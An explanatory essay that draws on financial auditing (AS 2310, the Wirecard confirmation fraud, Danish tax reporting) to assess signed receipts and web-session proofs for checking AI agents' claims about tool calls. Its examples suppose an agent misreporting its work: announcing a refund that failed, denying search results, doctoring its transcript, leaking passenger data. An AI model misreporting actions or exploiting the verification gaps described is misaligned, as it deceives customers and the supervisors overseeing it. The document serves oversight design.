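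Financial auditors depend on answers like this. An auditor checking whether a company has the money it claims can't enter the bank's systems, so they write to the bank. Auditors call this external confirmation. The international standard for it is ISA 505, and the American standard is the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, whose current version applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

### How auditors question a bank

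Under AS 2310, the auditor must control the exchange by choosing what to confirm, sending the request directly to the bank and receiving the reply directly from the bank. The company under audit may not carry either message, since it could change them. If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again. An online service may pass the messages on only if the company cannot override the service's safeguards. When the PCAOB replaced the older standard, it cited continuing problems found in its inspections, as well as enforcement cases against auditors for failures such as losing control of the exchange.

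An airline supervisor can apply the same principle by getting the processor's answer without going through the AI agent. An agent that relays the answer could misreport it, just as it could misreport the refund.

The wording of the question matters too. If the auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance of €5 million, a busy clerk may agree without checking. *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), from the British audit regulator, the FRC, warns of this and suggests leaving the amount blank for the bank to fill in. However, fewer banks may reply, because a blank form takes more work. For the airline, "What refunds have you paid on this booking?" is a safer question than "Did you pay $686?"

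If no reply comes, the auditor must not treat that as agreement. AS 2310 requires the auditor to follow up and then look for other evidence, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's own secure website. A spoken answer alone counts as no reply. The FRC adds that a missing reply can indicate a fraud risk the auditor had not noticed. If no other evidence will do, the auditor has to consider how the missing reply affects the audit opinion. Michigan's MiDAS system, by contrast, went straight from a missing reply to a finding of fraud.

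Asking for a reply only if something is wrong takes less work. The airline could email passengers and ask them to get in touch if their refund hasn't arrived. Suppose 70 of 1,000 refund announcements are false, and 30% of the affected passengers write back. The airline hears from 21 of them, but 49 of the 979 silent passengers are still waiting for money. A passenger's silence lowers the chance of a missing refund only from 7% to 5%. Auditors call such requests negative confirmations. Under AS 2310, they aren't sufficient evidence on their own, and the FRC's standard prohibits them.

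### How Wirecard got past its auditors

Wirecard, a German payments company in the country's leading share index, had claimed to have €1.9 billion in escrow accounts, in which a third party holds money on someone else's behalf. On June 22, 2020, it announced that the money was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

Wirecard said it used escrow accounts to settle with partners in Asia, who handled payments in countries where it had no licence. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reports that between 2016 and 2018 the auditor, Ernst & Young, checked funds supposedly held at OCBC Bank by relying on screenshots and documents from Wirecard itself and from a trustee in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

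The trustee had lied. According to Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), R Shanmugaratnam, a director of the accounting firm Citadelle, issued 13 letters between March 2016 and April 2018 falsely stating that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard. Singapore Law Watch's *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years jail for Sporean* describes the sum as spread over three financial years. In January 2026, a court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to 10 years in prison and James Henry O'Sullivan, a businessman who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half years. Both said they would appeal.

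Controlling the exchange would not have stopped this, because Citadelle was a real company and a letter it sent directly to the auditor would still have been false. The auditor needed an answer from the bank, because the bank's ledger would have settled the question and the trustee had a business relationship with Wirecard to protect. Under the current AS 2310, auditors are to consider whether the party they ask has a reason to mislead them.

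A person who signs a false letter may not know it is false. Singapore Police Force's *Director convicted and jailed four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence* (2024) describes a director at another firm, Strategic, who signed seven letters at Shanmugaratnam's request. He made no effort to check the firm's bank balance and didn't know what the letters were for.

Several confirmations are also weak evidence if they come from parties who all depend on the same company. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* says that Martin Wambach, an investigator for the German parliament, found Wirecard's 2018 data were not detailed enough to check individual transactions by the Asian partners. EY had apparently validated the revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from those partners and the trustee.

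### Income that someone else reports

Auditors ask about particular accounts, while tax authorities require employers and banks to report everyone's wages and interest. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much people evade tax on such income, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority selected half of them at random for a thorough audit.

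The 2010 working-paper version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer had reported. The rate for third-party-reported income hardly varied between types of income, and NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* puts it between 0.2% and 0.9%.

Of every 1,000 kroner of income, third parties reported 950. Taxpayers hid about 3 of those and about 18 of the other 50, so the 5% of income without a third-party report accounted for almost 90% of the evasion.

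The authority chose at random whom to audit, but nobody assigned people at random to jobs with or without reporting. Someone who wants to hide income may look for work that pays in cash. The gap between 0.3% and 37% may therefore overstate how much reporting changes any one person's behaviour. It still shows that an authority can do little auditing of income that third parties report and concentrate on the rest.

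An airline could do something similar if its card processor sent it a daily file of all refunds. A program could compare the file with the agent's announcements, so nobody would have to choose which cases to check. But the file has to be detailed enough to answer the question. The income figures that misled Michigan and Australia also came from third parties, but they covered too long a period.

### Who produces the evidence

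Several recent proposals would record AI agents' actions in a form that a computer can check. Most of them use digital signatures, which let a reader confirm who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature can't show that the contents are true, so its value depends on who signs.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who can check it | What stays private | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
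| Receipt from the agent's own runtime | Which tool ran and what it returned | Whoever holds the runtime's secret key | Tool data the operator doesn't share | The company running the agent |
| Receipt signed by the service the agent called | What the service recorded about the call | The agent's owner | The contents, from everyone except the owner and the service | The service |
| Proof from an encrypted web session | What a website sent to a logged-in user | A verifier who took part, and anyone who trusts that verifier | Login details and the rest of the page | The website and the verifier |

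### Receipts from the agent's own software

A language model doesn't run tools itself. It writes a request, and an ordinary program called the runtime carries it out. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses this division to catch models that misreport what their tools returned:

1. The runtime executes the call and writes a receipt. This contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few extracted facts, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change.
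2. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number, and writes its answer. It labels each claim, for instance as direct tool output, an inference or a report that nothing was found.
4. A checking program compares each claim with the receipt it cites.

If the airline's agent announces a refund without having called the refund tool, there is no receipt to support it. If the agent tells a security analyst that a log search found nothing when it returned three records, the receipt contradicts the agent's claim.

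Basu tested the method on a benchmark of 1,800 scripted responses in four languages. An error had been deliberately inserted into 1,200 of the responses. The method detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found. The checks took less than 15 milliseconds per response. Because the errors were inserted for the test, these results don't show how often the method would catch the mistakes agents make in ordinary use.

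The model can't forge a receipt, but the company running the agent can, because it holds the key. Basu uses a type of signature in which the same secret key signs and checks receipts, so an outsider given the key to check a receipt could also forge one. The method is useful to a supervisor who trusts the company's software but not its language model, though it doesn't protect the passenger against a dishonest airline.

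According to the formula in the published design, the signature covers the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, which the checking program compares with the model's claims. Someone could therefore alter those fields without invalidating the signature, although a check against the original output would reveal the change.

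### One refund, from the agent's call to the owner's check

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes having the service that receives the call sign the receipt instead. The protocol, Sello, is meant for an owner who trusts neither the agent nor the company that operates it. Suppose the airline owns the agent, a software company runs it, and a card processor pays the refunds. A $686 refund would then work as follows:

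1. The agent asks the processor to refund $686 and presents an authorisation token. The token contains the airline's public encryption key, and its issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The processor checks the token and carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The processor writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, hashes of the request and the response, and a result: success, error or denied.
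4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the airline can read it, signs it with its own private key, and submits it to a public log. Outside witnesses countersign the log, so its operator can't quietly change an old entry.
5. The airline's supervisor computes a reference from the token and asks the log for every receipt with that reference.
6. The supervisor's software confirms that each receipt is in the log, looks up the processor's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.
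7. The supervisor compares the receipt with the agent's announcement.

The receipt contains only a hash of the request, not the amount. To check the $686, the supervisor needs a copy of the request. The copy can come from an untrusted source, such as the agent's transcript, because the supervisor can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the agent asked for $68.60 and then altered the transcript to show $686, the two hashes won't match.

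A "success" in the receipt may mean only that the processor accepted the request. In the earlier example, the payment system rejected the refund at 14:07. If the processor issues its receipt at 14:02, when it accepts the request, the receipt is genuine but the passenger still doesn't have the refund. The processor would have to issue another receipt when the payment settles or fails, or the agent would have to call again to check. Sello lets services add their own fields, so a processor could include the payment's status, but the protocol doesn't require it.

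The passenger can't read the receipt, because the processor encrypted it for the airline. Figuera suggests a future version that would also encrypt receipts for a regulator. The same method could in principle encrypt them for the passenger too.

Thieves who stole the processor's signing key could forge receipts with false dates. Sello therefore relies on when the log added each receipt. Once the processor reports the theft, the airline's software rejects every receipt logged after the reported time. Forgeries logged before then would still pass.

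Receipts require little computing time or storage. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to reach a public log. Each receipt was under half a kilobyte.

### Proof from a web session

TLSNotary is an attempt to get similar evidence without the processor's help. It relies on TLS, the encryption that browsers use for secure websites. At the start of a TLS session, the website proves its identity, and then the website and the user's browser agree on shared secret keys. A saved copy of the session can't convince anyone else, because the user has those keys too and could have written the website's half.

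TLSNotary solves this by bringing a verifier into the session. Suppose the airline wants to prove to an outside evaluator that the processor's website lists the refund as paid:

1. The airline's computer and the evaluator's computer connect to the website together. Each holds only part of the session keys, and they do the necessary calculations jointly. The website sees one ordinary visitor.
2. The airline logs in and opens the refund page. It can read the page but can't fake one, because that would require the evaluator's part of the keys.
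3. The airline commits to the page's contents in a form that it can't change later.
4. It reveals only the line about the $686 refund. The evaluator checks that this line was part of what the website sent, without learning the password or seeing other customers' refunds.

The airline could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, it could prove that the refund was at least $600 without giving the exact amount. The broader name zkTLS comes from such proofs, although not every system under that name uses them. Some zkTLS systems route the session through an intermediary that records the encrypted traffic. The evaluator then has to trust the intermediary and trust that nobody interfered with its connection to the website.

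An evaluator who takes part directly doesn't have to trust the airline, but anyone who later relies on the evaluator's signed report has to trust that the evaluator and the airline didn't conspire. In both cases, the website must be right about the refund.

The airline also chooses which page to open and when. A page loaded at 14:03 would not show the rejection at 14:07. But the evaluator knows when the session takes place and can insist on holding it after refunds normally settle.

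*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes using such evidence to decide when an AI agent gets paid. The customer's money would stay in escrow until the system had checked proof that the agent had done the task. For a purchase, this could be a TLSNotary proof of the order receipt.

### Genuine evidence can be incomplete

A real refund should leave a receipt with the processor, so the supervisor can check for one when an agent announces a refund. But a lack of receipts doesn't show that the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent sent passengers' data to a website that issues no receipts, the airline would see the same log as if the agent had done nothing. An honest runtime can record every call it makes, whereas each outside service can record only the calls it receives.

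Receipts can also exist without reaching the supervisor. Suppose the processor pays the refund, later reverses it, and signs a receipt each time. If the log returns only the first receipt, the supervisor can verify it and still wrongly conclude that the passenger has the money. Figuera acknowledges that Sello proves a returned receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt it should have. The operator may withhold a receipt, the search index may omit it, or the supervisor may have queried the wrong log.

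Figuera describes ways to close this gap. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could send every receipt to several independent logs. Sello's first version includes none of these.

An older method from accounting is to compare individual records with a total. If the processor signs a daily statement of 140 refunds worth $41,000, and the supervisor has found 139 receipts worth $40,314, one receipt for $686 is missing. This works only if the processor reports the total honestly. FRC raises a related problem for auditors who connect directly to a bank's software. The connection may show that the listed balances are accurate without showing that the list includes every account.

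A dishonest service can sign a false record, as Citadelle did. Figuera partially addresses this by comparing receipts from several services. If the airline's booking system and the card processor both took part in a refund, each should have a receipt for it. The comparison is useful only if the services are independent. Two systems that belong to the airline could contain the same false entry, so a passenger would have more reason to believe the processor or her own bank.

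### What is in use and what is still a proposal

External confirmation and third-party reporting of income are long established, but the new kinds of evidence for AI agents are at a much earlier stage. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) used documentation from four large vendors to rate the readiness of 20 ways to oversee AI models in use, including cryptographic signing of tool calls.

Two of the four, Anthropic and Google, sign parts of their models' output. When a customer's software sends a model's earlier reasoning back to continue a task, the signature lets the vendor check that its own model produced the text. Google also signs requests to use tools, and one of its models rejects a conversation if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that tool requests have the right structure but doesn't sign them, and Amazon keeps audit logs without signing each call.

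Ansari therefore rates tool-call signing as currently deployable, though a second rater put it one step lower. However, the signature comes from the model's vendor, not from the service the agent called. A signature from Google can show that Gemini asked for a refund, but not that the card processor paid it. According to Ansari, no vendor yet offers the stronger form, which lets an outside party verify where a tool call came from.

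Secure hardware might eventually make runtime receipts more trustworthy. It can certify which program is running, so an outsider could check that the operator hadn't swapped in a runtime that falsifies receipts. Ansari estimates this is two or three years away for the vendors' AI services, because the hardware exists but none of them offers it through the interface customers use to call a model.

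Sello has a working reference implementation, but Figuera puts its adoption in 2026 at zero. Figuera also compares it with seven other receipt systems and classifies none of them as signed by the called service, although in one, Signet, the server signs its response with its own key. In most of the others, the signing key belongs to the agent or its operator.

Services have little reason to issue receipts, since they would bear the cost and the agent's owner would get the benefit. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment networks could make settlement depend on them, or customers could pay more for services that issue them. Danish employers and British banks report what they know because the law requires them to.

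An airline doesn't have to wait for any of this. AS 2310 and the FRC's version of ISA 505 allow auditors to look at the record holder's data directly, for example through a web portal. If the card processor offers a read-only account, the airline can give the login to its supervisor and keep it separate from the agent's runtime, so the company that operates the agent can't change what the supervisor sees.
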